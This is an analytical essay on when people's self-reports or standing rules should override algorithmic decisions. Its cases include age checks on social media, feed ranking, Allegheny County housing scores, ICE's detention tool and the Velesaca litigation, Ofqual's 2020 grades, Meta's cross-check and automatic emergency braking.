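Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, of whom 200 are minors. An age-estimation model flags 180 of the minors and mistakenly flags 80 of the 800 adults. The platform restricts every flagged account but gives users a way to lift the flag.

The platform could accept a bare statement of age, which 80 per cent of the flagged minors would use to get past, or it could ask for a document, which 2 per cent of them would get around. We assume for now that all 80 adults use whichever route the platform offers.

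| | Model alone | Statement lifts the flag | Document lifts the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors still flagged, of 200 | 180 | 36 | 176 |
| Adults still flagged, of 800 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total errors | 100 | 164 | 24 |
| Adults among those whose flag is lifted | – | 36% | 96% |

Both routes remove the flag from the adults, but the statement also removes it from most of the minors. Overrides by statement fall short of the break-even point, because the model was wrong in only 36 per cent of the cases in which they remove the flag. If the platform dropped the model and asked all 1,000 users their age, it would catch 40 minors instead of 36, assuming the same share of minors lied.

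The statement fails because flagged adults and flagged minors make it at similar rates. A flagged adult is only 1.25 times as likely as a flagged minor to claim to be an adult, but 50 times as likely to pass the document check. Even if only 40 per cent of the flagged minors lied, the platform would restrict just 108 of its 200 minors. Total errors would fall to 92, fewer than with the model alone, so a manager who watched the error count would see an improvement while the protection of children got much worse.

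The table doesn't account for adults who have no suitable document or won't upload one to a social network. If 30 of the 80 stayed restricted for that reason, total errors would be 54, still far fewer than with the statement. The platform could reduce this number by accepting several kinds of proof.

### Rules against relying on stated age

Regulators in Britain and Australia make the same distinction between self-declared age and other age checks. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, requires some online services to check users' ages with "highly effective" age assurance. Ofcom's *Age assurance and children’s access* says that a method must be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. It accepts credit card checks, mobile network checks, digital identity services and certain kinds of age estimation. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* adds open banking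 and matching a user to a photo ID, and lists self-declaration among the methods that cannot be highly effective.

Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, planned to use a government trial of age-checking technology to inform its guidance, according to its *Key steps on the journey to a social media minimum age*. AEI's *Identifying Under-16s for Social Media Management the Australian Way* reports that the trial found self-declaration, a parent's confirmation and third-party vouching unsatisfactory on their own, though platforms could combine them with other methods.

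The resulting guidance also protects people whom a model misclassifies. Out-Law News reports that platforms can't rely on stated age alone, but they must offer an accessible review to users who believe they have been wrongly flagged as under 16. Platforms also can't make government ID the only way to prove age. The rules therefore require a way to override the model and let platforms choose the evidence, as long as it is more than the user's word.

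Some platforms offer facial age estimation, which uses a learned model to estimate a user's age from an image of his face. Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules, says eSafety* describes the first compliance report from the regulator, eSafety, in March 2026. The regulator considers the method effective for people well above or below the age limit, but the model makes more errors for children close to 16. The regulator also found that children could repeat the same check until they got the result they wanted.

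Repetition can undo a fairly accurate model. If a 15-year-old has a 20 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, his chance of passing at least once in five is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent.

Attempts with the same face won't be fully independent, but a child can change the lighting or the angle. A platform could limit the number of attempts or require a different kind of proof after a failure.

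Platforms also made the opposite mistake by prompting children who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check. A 14-year-old who admits his age gives up something he wants, so his statement is much more credible than a claim to be 18. The age check replaced that statement with weaker evidence, an estimate that is least reliable near the age limit. A sensible platform would check only users who say they are old enough.

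Many platforms were not checking ages at all. In *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026), testers opened 50 accounts with a stated age of 16, and nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof. *No age checks for half of Australian kids* (Biometric Update) reports that, in a survey for the regulator, the share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 per cent to 42.1 per cent in about three months. Just over half said their account had stayed active because nobody had asked them to prove their age. *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the number of children in the follow-up at 803, which gives the 42.1 per cent figure a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way.

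These figures are self-reports too, but the children had little reason to lie. Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online* notes that the law penalises neither children nor their parents, while platforms face penalties of up to A$54.6 million. More than 80 per cent of children still used a restricted platform, though some may have done so without an account. The results so far are a poor test of age-estimation models, since so many children never faced one. The rule could also change, because legal challenges are due to be heard in November 2026, according to EconoTimes.

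### Asking readers what they want to see

People have much less reason to give misleading answers to a system that exists to serve them. Social media feeds are a good example. Most platforms rank posts with models that predict engagement, such as whether a user will reply to a post or linger on it. Engagement is an imperfect proxy for what users value, because people often linger on things they would rather not have seen.

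Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this proxy with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of these in random order, saying what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

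The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings vary.

| Users' rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other political side | −0.17 |
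| Wanting to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

So the algorithm served its users slightly better than the plain chronological feed overall, and worse on politics.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the users' own answers. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets as 1 if he wanted to see more like it, 0 if he was indifferent and −1 if he didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with the algorithm's feed, this one contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan and hostile content. (It was bound to please users more, since their ratings determined what went into it.)

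The drawback was that the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The users had no reason to misstate their preferences, but they preferred to hear less from their opponents.

The small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, may partly explain this. Users might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if there had been more of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the researchers had not planned this part of the analysis. In another variant, the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favor of those that did not express hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. It still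 follows users' answers but adds a limit they had not asked for.

Whether stated preferences serve the system's purpose also depends on whose purpose it is. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. If the company adopted the model to hold people's attention, ranking posts by their stated preferences could defeat that purpose but still serve a user who opened the app to read things he values.

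Users rate very few of the posts they see, so a platform can't build a whole feed from their ratings. It can instead train a model to predict how they would rate each post, and rank posts by those predictions. The self-reports then become the model's training target and no longer have to override anything.

### Housing for people who may not want to talk

Allegheny County runs the child-protection hotline that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. It also uses a model to rank homeless people for long-term housing. In 2019, the county assessed more than 2,000 households for about 800 places. Until August 2020, staff ranked applicants with the VI-SPDAT, a survey used across the United States that asks about matters such as self-harm, drug use and risky sex.

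An applicant could gain by exaggerating these problems, because a higher score meant a better chance of housing, but the county was more worried that applicants would not report them. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) explains that accurate answers depended on the person's memory and willingness to disclose stigmatising facts, and that being asked for them in a crisis could be traumatic. The county therefore wanted a tool that relied less on applicants' answers, mainly for the applicants' sake.

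The replacement, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, gives a score from 1 to 10 based on records of jail stays, medical care, child welfare, shelter use and other services. It combines four models, each predicting one kind of harm over the next 12 months if the person remains unhoused. The county developed a fallback survey for the roughly 5 per cent of people with too little data.

The next table compares their accuracy on the measure where random guessing scores 50 per cent. The figures for the four separate models come from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026).

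| Harm within 12 months | VI-SPDAT | Combined score from records | Separate model for that harm | Fallback survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health inpatient stay | 59% | 71% | 79% | 78% |
| Jail booking | 57% | 72% | 83% | 70% |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 57% | 66% | 75% | 74% |
| Shelter stay or contact with street outreach | 52% | 68% | 71% | 55% |

The model clearly beats the old survey, but the fallback does surprisingly well on medical harms for a tool that relies on self-reports. The fallback's figures are probably more comparable with those of the separate models than with the combined score, because the county compares them with a range of 74 to 84 per cent for the model.

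The fallback is also a learned model, with self-reports as its inputs. Its questions come from the VI-SPDAT. Researchers compared people's past answers with what happened to them afterwards, and fitted weights to the answers that best predicted three of the four harms. Much of the old survey's poor accuracy therefore seems to have come from how it scored the answers, and less than one might assume from false or incomplete answers. The county still had good reasons to switch, since using records spares most applicants the interview.

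In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) examined how the county used the two scores together before it added the model for homelessness. Staff had to use the fallback if the person's county record was less than 90 days old, if he had recently moved to the county or lived there only on and off, or if he was fleeing domestic violence and might have been unable to use services. They sometimes used it in other cases and had to record why. The computer still produced a score from the records, and the county used the higher of the two scores.

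This rule protects people who find it hard to talk, because a low score on the survey can't hurt them. But it also gives an advantage to anyone who gets two chances at a high score. If each score had a 10 per cent chance of being a 10 and the two were unrelated, someone with both would have a 19 per cent chance of at least one 10. Scores for the same person will be related, which reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it.

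White clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to receive the fallback survey, largely because the county had poorer data on white clients. Cheng and colleagues found no evidence of a racial gap in services among people whom staff assessed only from records, but white clients were much more likely to be served among those who took the survey. White clients had tended to score higher on the old survey. The new tool removed most of that difference, but the overall gap in services did not shrink.

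The higher-score rule can't be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues also point to differences in chronic homelessness, disability and veteran status, which affect eligibility. But the county could remove the extra chance the rule creates by using only the survey score when the records are too thin and only the model's score otherwise. People with thin records who are reluctant to talk would then lose some protection, and staff would have to identify those cases individually.

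The county already allows for this. Applicants can't opt out of the model if there is enough data, but staff can take a case to a conference if the score doesn't fit what the applicant has told them. Staff also ask everyone whether they are homeless because of domestic violence, and refer people who say yes to specialised programmes with their own beds. This has become more important since the 2025 update, which gave future homelessness half the weight in the score. In the county's comparison of the two versions, women's share of the single people with the top score fell from 30 to 23 per cent, because men were more likely to become homeless again. A woman fleeing her husband may have almost no county record, and her own account may be the only evidence of the danger.

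### Who is watching the television

Television viewers usually have little to gain by lying about who they are. Companies that measure audiences need to know who is in the room as well as what is on the screen, and can either ask viewers to log in or identify them with a camera. Log-ins are a problem mainly because they take effort, and people forget to press the button when they sit down or leave the room without logging out. A viewer might also skip the log-in for a programme he is embarrassed to watch, but the main benefit of replacing log-ins with a camera is that nobody has to log in by hand.

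Both methods featured in a patent dispute between Nielsen, an audience measurement company, and its rival TVision. According to Ex Parte's summary of TVision's challenge, an earlier Nielsen design prompted viewers for manual input, and TVision proposed combining it with another inventor's automatic face recognition. Nielsen's later patent uses a camera for both a "people counter", which looks for heads and faces and can work with low-resolution images, and a "person identifier", which compares detected faces with stored ones and needs sharper images.

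On 14 August 2026, the Federal Circuit upheld a decision that the challenged claims in Nielsen's patent were obvious. Judge Dyk's opinion in *Nielsen Company (US), LLC v. TVision Insights, Inc* (2026) depends on a scientific paper about analysing faces at reduced resolution. Nielsen argued that the paper was irrelevant because its patent addressed the narrower problem of frequently using a light, which drains power, produces heat and annoys people. The court replied that a patent can address problems beyond those it names, and that the challenged claims did not mention a light. The court didn't discuss whether log-ins or cameras identify viewers more reliably. Nielsen accepted that face recognition was already common in audience measurement.

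A company could combine the two methods by letting people log in, using the camera only to count heads, and prompting viewers when the numbers differ. If the numbers match in 85 of 100 sessions, viewers would have to respond to only 15 prompts. The company could then detect when a viewer forgot to log in, though not when a son logged in as his father, and it wouldn't have to store anyone's face.

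## Standing overrides that change the rule for a whole class of cases

If staff in Allegheny County think an applicant's housing score is too low, they can take her case to a conference, but they first have to look at her circumstances. Suppose the county instead told them to put every applicant under 25 at the bottom of the list. To apply this standing override, staff would need to know only an applicant's age. The list would no longer reflect the differences between young applicants that the county uses its model to find.

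### Whether the facts still matter

A test of a standing override is whether the decision still depends on the facts of the case. If everyone in the affected class would get the same decision, even when their circumstances differ in ways that matter to the system's purpose, the system has stopped working for that class, even if it still produces a score for each person.

A standing override also gives up the main advantage of a good reviewer, her ability to pick out the cases where the output is probably wrong. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 400 of 1,000 detainees and is right about 340 of them. An officer who reads the files reverses 40 of the recommendations, 30 of them rightly, so errors among the 400 fall from 60 to 40. A rule that detains all 400 corrects all 60 errors but adds 340 new ones. The rule would be better than the officer's review only if releasing the wrong person were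 more than 11 times as bad as detaining someone needlessly.

A rule that passes the test can still be bad, because the decision may depend on the wrong facts. Failing the test is harmless if the differences within the class don't matter. For example, a hospital that enrols every dialysis patient in its care programme ignores how the patients differ, but this does no harm if all of them need the programme.

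### How a detention tool lost two of its answers

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Risk Classification Assessment across the country since January 2013. The assessment is a set of scored rules and not a learned model, because officials chose its points and cut-offs and revised them as enforcement priorities changed. But it gives officers a recommendation that they can override, and its history shows what can happen when an agency turns overrides into a rule.

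US law requires ICE to detain some of the people it arrests, such as those with certain convictions. For many others, section 236(a) of the Immigration and Nationality Act lets ICE choose between detention, release on a bond of at least $1,500, and release on conditions without a bond. The regulations allow an officer to release people who satisfy the officer that they are not dangerous and will probably attend their hearings.

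The assessment was supposed to make these choices more consistent and tie detention to risk. It also had to identify people whom detention would particularly harm, such as those with a serious illness or sole care of a child. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, describe how it combined database records with an interview to rate each person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. It then gave one of four recommendations:

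- detain without bond
- detain, but allow release on a bond of a stated amount
- leave the decision to a supervisor
- release.

An officer recorded whether he agreed and gave reasons if he did not, and a supervisor made the final decision.

In February 2015, under President Obama, ICE removed the bond recommendation. It also changed the scoring to match new priorities, which focused on recent arrivals and people with serious convictions. Anyone who had entered the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 could no longer count as a low flight risk, whatever their family ties or address. The output still depended on facts about the person, but the date someone arrived is weak evidence of whether they will come to court.

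Koulish and Evans analysed ICE records for the New York City area that the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had obtained under freedom of information law. The percentages below are calculated from their counts of people whom the law did not require ICE to detain. Some totals in their report differ slightly, which can change a percentage by about one point.

| Year | People | Detained without bond | Offered bond | Released |
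|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,159 | 60% | 22% | 19% |
| 2014 | 3,920 | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| 2015 | 1,926 | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| 2016 | 1,525 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 2017 | 2,969 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 2018 | 3,288 | 99% | 0% | 1% |

Most of the increase in detention came in 2015, two years before the tool lost its release recommendation. The loss of bond accounts for 12 of the 32 percentage points, and a drop in releases accounts for the other 20, although the tool could still recommend release. The harsher scoring probably contributed. The change in whom ICE arrested may have contributed too, since the number of cases halved and the new priorities targeted people with more serious records.

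In 2014, ICE detained without bond 35 per cent of the people whom the tool rated low on both danger and flight. After the February 2015 changes, it detained about 67 per cent. The change in arrests can't easily explain this increase. The new scoring had made it harder to get a low rating, so this group should, if anything, have been safer than before.

### When dissent becomes the rule

In February 2017, soon after President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security told officers to enforce immigration law against everyone who had violated it, regardless of criminal history. The tool still recommended release for people with two low ratings. Koulish and Evans found that supervisors began to disagree with it much more often. For people rated a low danger to the public, the override rate rose from about 15 per cent in February to almost 40 per cent in May.

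In June 2017, ICE removed the release recommendation from its tool, and the override rate quickly fell because the tool no longer gave the recommendation that supervisors rejected. The change gave the tool no new information about anybody's risk, but anyone monitoring the override rate would have thought the tool had improved.

Koulish and Evans say that officers "trained" the algorithm through their dissent. ICE said it judged the algorithm partly by how often staff overrode it, which gave the designers a reason to change it to suit the staff. Evans and Koulish (2020) report in *Manipulating Risk* that ICE had previously altered the scores and risk thresholds to reduce overrides. They also found that during the national launch, ICE told supervisors they could override the algorithm based on existing local policy. An override could therefore reflect an office's usual practice rather than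 anything about the person being assessed.

The timing fits this account, but doesn't prove that dissent caused the change in June 2017. The new enforcement policy could have caused both the overrides and the redesign. Either way, the episode shows a danger in US bank regulators' former advice to treat frequent overrides as a sign that a model needs revision. Frequent overrides may instead mean that staff are pursuing a different goal. Before changing the tool, ICE could have checked whether the low-risk people it had released were missing their hearings or committing crimes.

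David Hausman, then a doctoral candidate at Stanford, found a clear effect on detention in an analysis he prepared for the lawsuit that followed. The next table uses his counts to compare people rated low on both risks with everyone else.

| Period | Low on both risks: detained without bond | Everyone else: detained without bond | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 53% (465 of 874) | 72% | 19 points |
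| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 96% (310 of 322) | 98% | 2 points |

The gap measures how much a low rating reduced the chance of detention. Before June 2017, a low rating reduced it considerably, though detention was still fairly likely. Afterwards, a low rating made almost no difference. The earlier period includes 2015 and 2016, when the rating had already lost some of its effect, so a low rating in 2013 or 2014 would have helped more than the average for that period.

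This comparison is better evidence than another that Koulish and Evans use. They point out that by 2019, people rated low, medium and high for danger each made up about a third of those detained without bond, and conclude that risk no longer mattered. But those shares also depend on whom ICE arrests. If it arrests more low-risk people, their share of detainees will rise even if officers assess each case carefully.

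### *Velesaca v. Decker*

In February 2020, NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued ICE on behalf of people its New York office had detained without bond. They alleged that the office had followed an unannounced "No-Release Policy" since mid-2017. They argued that the policy broke the immigration statute and its regulations, the constitutional right to due process, the Administrative Procedure Act (which governs how federal agencies act), and a law against disability discrimination.

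Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction on 31 March 2020 and gave his full reasons on 4 May. In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, another name for the same case, Hellerstein said the main dispute was whether the policy existed. ICE did not argue that such a policy would be lawful. It accepted that it had to assess each person individually and insisted that it was doing so.

Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove otherwise. ICE had gone from releasing around 30 per cent of people, with or without bond, to around 2 per cent. The agency replied that 2,108 of its 2,477 arrests in New York in the 2019 fiscal year involved a conviction or pending charges. But it didn't claim that this share had risen sharply in 2017, and other evidence showed that it was arresting more people without a criminal record. ICE also pointed out that the tool was sending more cases to supervisors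 and that staff were departing from its recommendations more often, but neither fact explained why supervisors had almost stopped releasing anyone.

A senior ICE official swore that no such policy existed. Hellerstein gave this little weight because ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". He added that a policy need not be in writing for a court to set it aside. If the policy exists, it breaks ICE's own regulations, which the *Accardi* principle requires the agency to follow. It would also change policy without the explanation that the Administrative Procedure Act requires.

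The injunction barred the New York office from treating requests for release more strictly than it had before 6 June 2017, but it did not order ICE to release anybody. A person entitled to an individual assessment could still be refused release. An immigration judge considered the case of Jose Velesaca, the first plaintiff, individually and refused him bond because he had two convictions for drink-driving.

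The court decided provisionally that ICE's officers were probably not making the individual assessments the law required. It observed that ICE seemed to have changed the tool so that it recommended release less often, but did not hold that the change was unlawful or order ICE to reverse it. It also denied the plaintiffs relief under disability law for lack of evidence. The case never went to trial.

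The plaintiffs went further, alleging in their complaint that after mid-2017 the tool's only "substantive" recommendation was detention without bond. NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, a web page on the case, says that the program "automatically recommends that all immigrants be detained". The later settlement describes a tool that can either recommend detention or leave the supervisor to choose between detention and release under supervision.

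So the tool itself still passed the test in a limited way, because its output could vary with the facts. Those facts would still have mattered if supervisors had released many of the people the tool referred to them, but they released almost none. The test therefore has to cover the final decisions as well as the software, since an unwritten habit can override the tool as thoroughly as a change to its code.

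### A settlement about procedure

The plaintiffs could compare the injunction's standard with past figures, but the standard was imprecise. Hellerstein saw no need to determine exactly when between 2015 and 2017 the change had happened. But ICE had released or offered bond to 40 per cent of eligible people in 2013 and 2014 and only 5 per cent in 2016. A return to the practice of 2014 would therefore have helped many more people than a return to that of early 2017, which would have helped some low-risk people and changed little for the rest.

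ICE asked the court to modify the injunction, lost, and appealed, but withdrew the appeal in October 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. Two months later, the plaintiffs asked the court to enforce the injunction. Their brief, NYCLU (2020), said ICE still read the injunction as requiring only generic "individualized custody determinations", a formula they said the court had already rejected as "useless".

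The settlement of 10 March 2022 nevertheless relies on almost the same words. In the *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022), ICE admits no wrongdoing but agrees to make individual determinations, normally within 48 hours of arrest, and not to adopt a blanket policy of refusing release without considering each person's circumstances. Officers must complete a worksheet and consider disability and, if they set a bond, what the person can afford, but the settlement does not guarantee anyone a particular outcome.

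ICE had to remind officers that they could still release people, with or without bond, and that the tool "is not the final decisionmaker", but it did not have to restore the old recommendations. That is a weak remedy. Kentucky judges became markedly more lenient when the state added a recommendation to risk scores they could already see, so there is some reason to think that removing one has an effect that a reminder may not reverse.

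In March 2025, as the three-year settlement was about to expire, the plaintiffs went back to court. They accused the New York office of releasing one person and offering bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which cites a Law360 report. On 7 August, Hellerstein ruled that ICE was not complying. He found that 0.8 per cent of cases since the settlement had ended in release and 0.4 per cent in a bond, Newsday reports. He wrote that the office "has not changed its policies or practices in any measurable way".

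He ordered the two sides to agree on a compliance plan. His order extends monitoring by a day for each day ICE fails to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. But one of the plaintiffs' lawyers told City Limits that it wasn't clear what compliance would look like. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in its July 2026 docket update.

The lawyer's uncertainty is understandable, because an officer can fill in a worksheet for each person and still detain everyone, and the parties can't use the settlement to contest his individual decisions. A low release rate is strong grounds for suspicion but not proof, since an office that arrested only dangerous people would also release very few. Comparing release rates for people with different risks would be more informative. The plaintiffs' lawyers can do this because the settlement requires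 ICE to give them each person's danger and flight scores along with the final decision. If low-risk people are released at about the same rate as everyone else over hundreds of cases, the worksheets are probably not affecting decisions.

### Teachers' grades in place of a model

A standing override can also make decisions depend more closely on the individual. In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. The education secretary asked Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to keep the grade distribution similar to earlier years. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest.

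Ofqual didn't trust teachers' grades to keep standards stable, so it relied mainly on their rankings of pupils. For A-levels, the exams that decide university places, its statistical model estimated how many of each grade a school should get in a subject. The model used the school's recent results and how well its current pupils had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors. It then assigned the grades in rank order. It counts as a learned model because its estimates came from past data. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because there was too little data to use the model.

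When pupils received their results on 13 August, about 39 per cent of the model's grades were lower than the ones teachers had submitted. After four days of protest, Ofqual let every pupil keep the higher of the two grades.

| A-level grades in England | Share at A or A* |
|---|---|
| Exams, 2019 | 25.2% |
| Ofqual's model, 2020 | 27.6% |
| Final grades after the reversal, 2020 | 38.1% |

If the purpose was to keep standards stable, the reversal defeated it. The share of top grades rose by almost 13 percentage points in a year, and universities could no longer assume that an A meant what it had in 2019. The model had kept standards much more stable.

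The model had treated pupils as members of a school. An outstanding pupil at a school that rarely got top grades could miss one because of how earlier pupils had performed, and nothing she had written that year could change how many top grades were available. The teachers' grades at least depended on a judgement of her own work, so the override improved this aspect of the system's purpose.

The override left some unfairness in the grades. Pupils whose teachers had graded strictly now competed for university places with pupils whose teachers had been more generous. Letting everyone keep the higher grade protected those whom the model had favoured, but it also meant that mistakes by either the model or the teacher could only push grades up. No rule could have fully met both aims that August, because nobody had the exam papers that normally show how good each pupil is.

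### Extra review for listed accounts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses automated systems and human reviewers to find posts that break its rules. Its cross-check programme made an exception for certain users, including politicians, celebrities, news organisations and business partners. If the normal process found that a post from one of these users broke the rules, Meta usually left the post up until further reviewers had looked at it.

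Meta had a good reason to want a second look. It told the Oversight Board, which it created to review its moderation decisions, that it tried to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day. Even if 99 per cent of those attempts were right, it would make a million mistakes a day, and wrongly removing a journalist's post during an election can do a lot of harm.

The Board criticised the programme in a December 2022 opinion. It found that decisions on posts from listed users took more than five days on average, during which harmful posts could spread widely. Meta had not tracked whether the extra reviews led to more accurate decisions. Although Meta described cross-check as a way to protect human rights, the Board thought it was "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns".

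In cross-check, somebody eventually read each post and judged it by its content, but until then, whether the public could see it depended on who had posted it. A post gets most of its views soon after it appears, so the delay could defeat much of the purpose of removing it, even if every final decision was right. The test should therefore also cover what happens while a case is waiting.

Meta also ran a form of cross-check that selected posts for a second review based on factors such as the topic and the likelihood of a mistake. Any user's posts could be selected, so accounts didn't have to be on a list to benefit. The Board recommended separating accounts that Meta protected for human rights reasons from those it protected for business reasons, and hiding the most harmful posts while they awaited review.

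In March 2023, Meta agreed to adopt 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part. It promised clearer criteria for its lists, regular audits of them and a smaller backlog. But it refused to label protected accounts publicly, so users still can't tell whether an account is on a list.

### The case for a standing override

Despite these examples, a standing override is sometimes better than asking people to correct cases one at a time. The clearest justification is a known fault that affects an identifiable class. If Allegheny County had discovered that its hotline software was returning false zeros, it should have hidden the score for every affected family at once. If it had left workers to spot the errors, whether a false score was caught would have depended on who took the call.

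A standing override passes the test if it replaces the faulty output with an assessment of each case. An override that gives everyone in the class the same answer can also be justified if the model's output is worse than that answer for the class as a whole. The organisation should define the class by the fault. For example, a fault in one hospital's records does not justify ignoring the scores of everyone over 70.

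A standing override is also justified when a law forbids or requires a certain decision, because the agency then can't let the decision vary with a risk score. Koulish and Evans report that about 35 per cent of the people in their New York data were subject to mandatory detention regardless of their individual risk. An officer who applies that rule is not defeating the tool's purpose, even if one objects to Congress's choice, because the tool has to work within the law.

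Standing rules also have advantages over officers' private judgement. An agency can publish a rule, invite objections and apply it equally, and a court can review it without inferring it from thousands of decisions. Hellerstein notes that the Supreme Court, in *Reno v. Flores* (1993), said that a duty to make individual determinations does not exclude "reasonable presumptions and generic rules". A presumption of detention for people who have missed hearings, for example, would still let someone show that she missed hers because she was in hospital. ICE's New York office published no rule that anyone could challenge, and in practice almost nobody's circumstances changed the result.

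In an emergency, there may be no time for anything better than a standing override. A hospital whose model starts giving absurd scores overnight should switch it off for the affected patients and look for the cause in the morning. It should also set a date when the override expires unless someone renews it, and keep recording the model's outputs in the background so that engineers can tell when the fault is gone.

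An emergency rule can have lasting effects even when there is a plan to end it. England relied on teachers' grades again in 2021, when the share of A-levels graded A or A* reached 44.3 per cent. Ofqual then lowered the share in two steps so that pupils who had missed months of school would not face the whole correction at once. The share did not return to near its old level until 2023, when it was 26.5 per cent.

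## Overriding automatic safety functions in vehicles and insulin pumps

A driver whose car brakes hard for no reason has only a second or two to respond, as does the driver behind, whereas a hospital has time to switch off a faulty model. Truck drivers have told US regulators about automatic braking that responded to the shadow of an overpass or to a guardrail on a bend, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. One federal investigation concerns 18 complaints about false braking in Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in their lane.

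Drivers need a way to override automatic emergency braking immediately. But the function exists for moments when the driver is making a mistake, and a driver who is about to hit something may still be pressing the accelerator. If any touch of the pedal cancels the braking, the function will not protect some of the people it was meant to protect.

### What counts as an override

An automatic emergency braking system uses sensors to detect an imminent crash. It brakes if the driver hasn't, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. In most recent cars, learned models recognise vehicles and pedestrians in the camera images, and engineers write the rules that use this information to control the brakes.

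The designer must first choose which driver action will cancel the braking. A good choice is one that drivers often take when the braking is a false alarm and rarely take in a real emergency. Suppose a fleet of cars brakes automatically 1,000 times, and 200 of these are false alarms. Suppose also that in a false alarm, 90 per cent of drivers put some pressure on the accelerator and 70 per cent press it firmly, while in a real emergency, 30 per cent still have a foot on the accelerator but only 3 per cent press it firmly.

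| What cancels the braking | Needed brakings lost, of 800 | False brakings stopped, of 200 | Share of overrides in which the car was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pressure on the accelerator | 240 | 180 | 43% |
| A firm new press | 24 | 140 | 85% |

If cancelling necessary braking is five times as bad as allowing false braking, overrides do more good than harm only when the car is wrong in more than 83 per cent of them. Requiring a firm press of the pedal just meets that standard, and accepting light pressure falls far short. But requiring a firm press leaves 60 drivers, instead of 20, unable to stop false braking with the pedal.

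Designers can also require the press to last a minimum time, which filters out slips of the foot. But half a second of hard braking takes about 8 mph off a car's speed, so a long delay would make the override useless in a false alarm.

Designers must then decide whether an override cancels the function or only suspends it. In ordinary cruise control, pressing the brake cancels the function until the driver turns it back on, while pressing the accelerator suspends it until he lifts his foot. Suspension protects people who forget to turn a function back on, but the driver has to know what the car has stopped doing in the meantime, and he will miss a dashboard message if he is looking away from it.

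### Rules on emergency braking

UN Regulation 152, which the European Union and many other countries apply to cars and vans, requires that the driver be able to interrupt both the collision warning and the braking. The driver can do this with any "positive action" that shows awareness of the emergency. The regulation's examples are kick-down (pressing the accelerator all the way) and operating the indicator. Kick-down is a sensible choice for the reasons above. The indicator seems weaker, since a driver may signal a turn without seeing the stopped car ahead.

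The US standard, FMVSS 127, does not require that any particular driver action interrupt automatic braking. In its tests, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, so a car can pass regardless of how it responds when a driver keeps pressing the pedal. The two sets of rules also differ on switching the function off.

| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver override | No required input | Required, by a positive action |
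| Off switch | No control solely for this purpose, except in law-enforcement vehicles | Allowed, with at least two deliberate actions and only at 10 km/h or less |
| After the driver switches it off | Not applicable to most cars | Function returns at the next start |
| Speed at which the car must avoid a vehicle ahead | Up to 62 mph (100 km/h) | Up to about 40 km/h if the vehicle is stationary |
| Guard against false alarms | Must not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or when passing between parked cars | Maker must minimise false alarms and demonstrate this in set scenarios |

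The UN approach gives a driver with a troublesome system some relief, and the automatic return limits the damage if he forgets about it. The US approach protects people from their own irritation, but it makes false alarms more serious because the owner can't turn the system off. (A control with another purpose, such as a towing mode, may still disable it if braking would be unsafe.)

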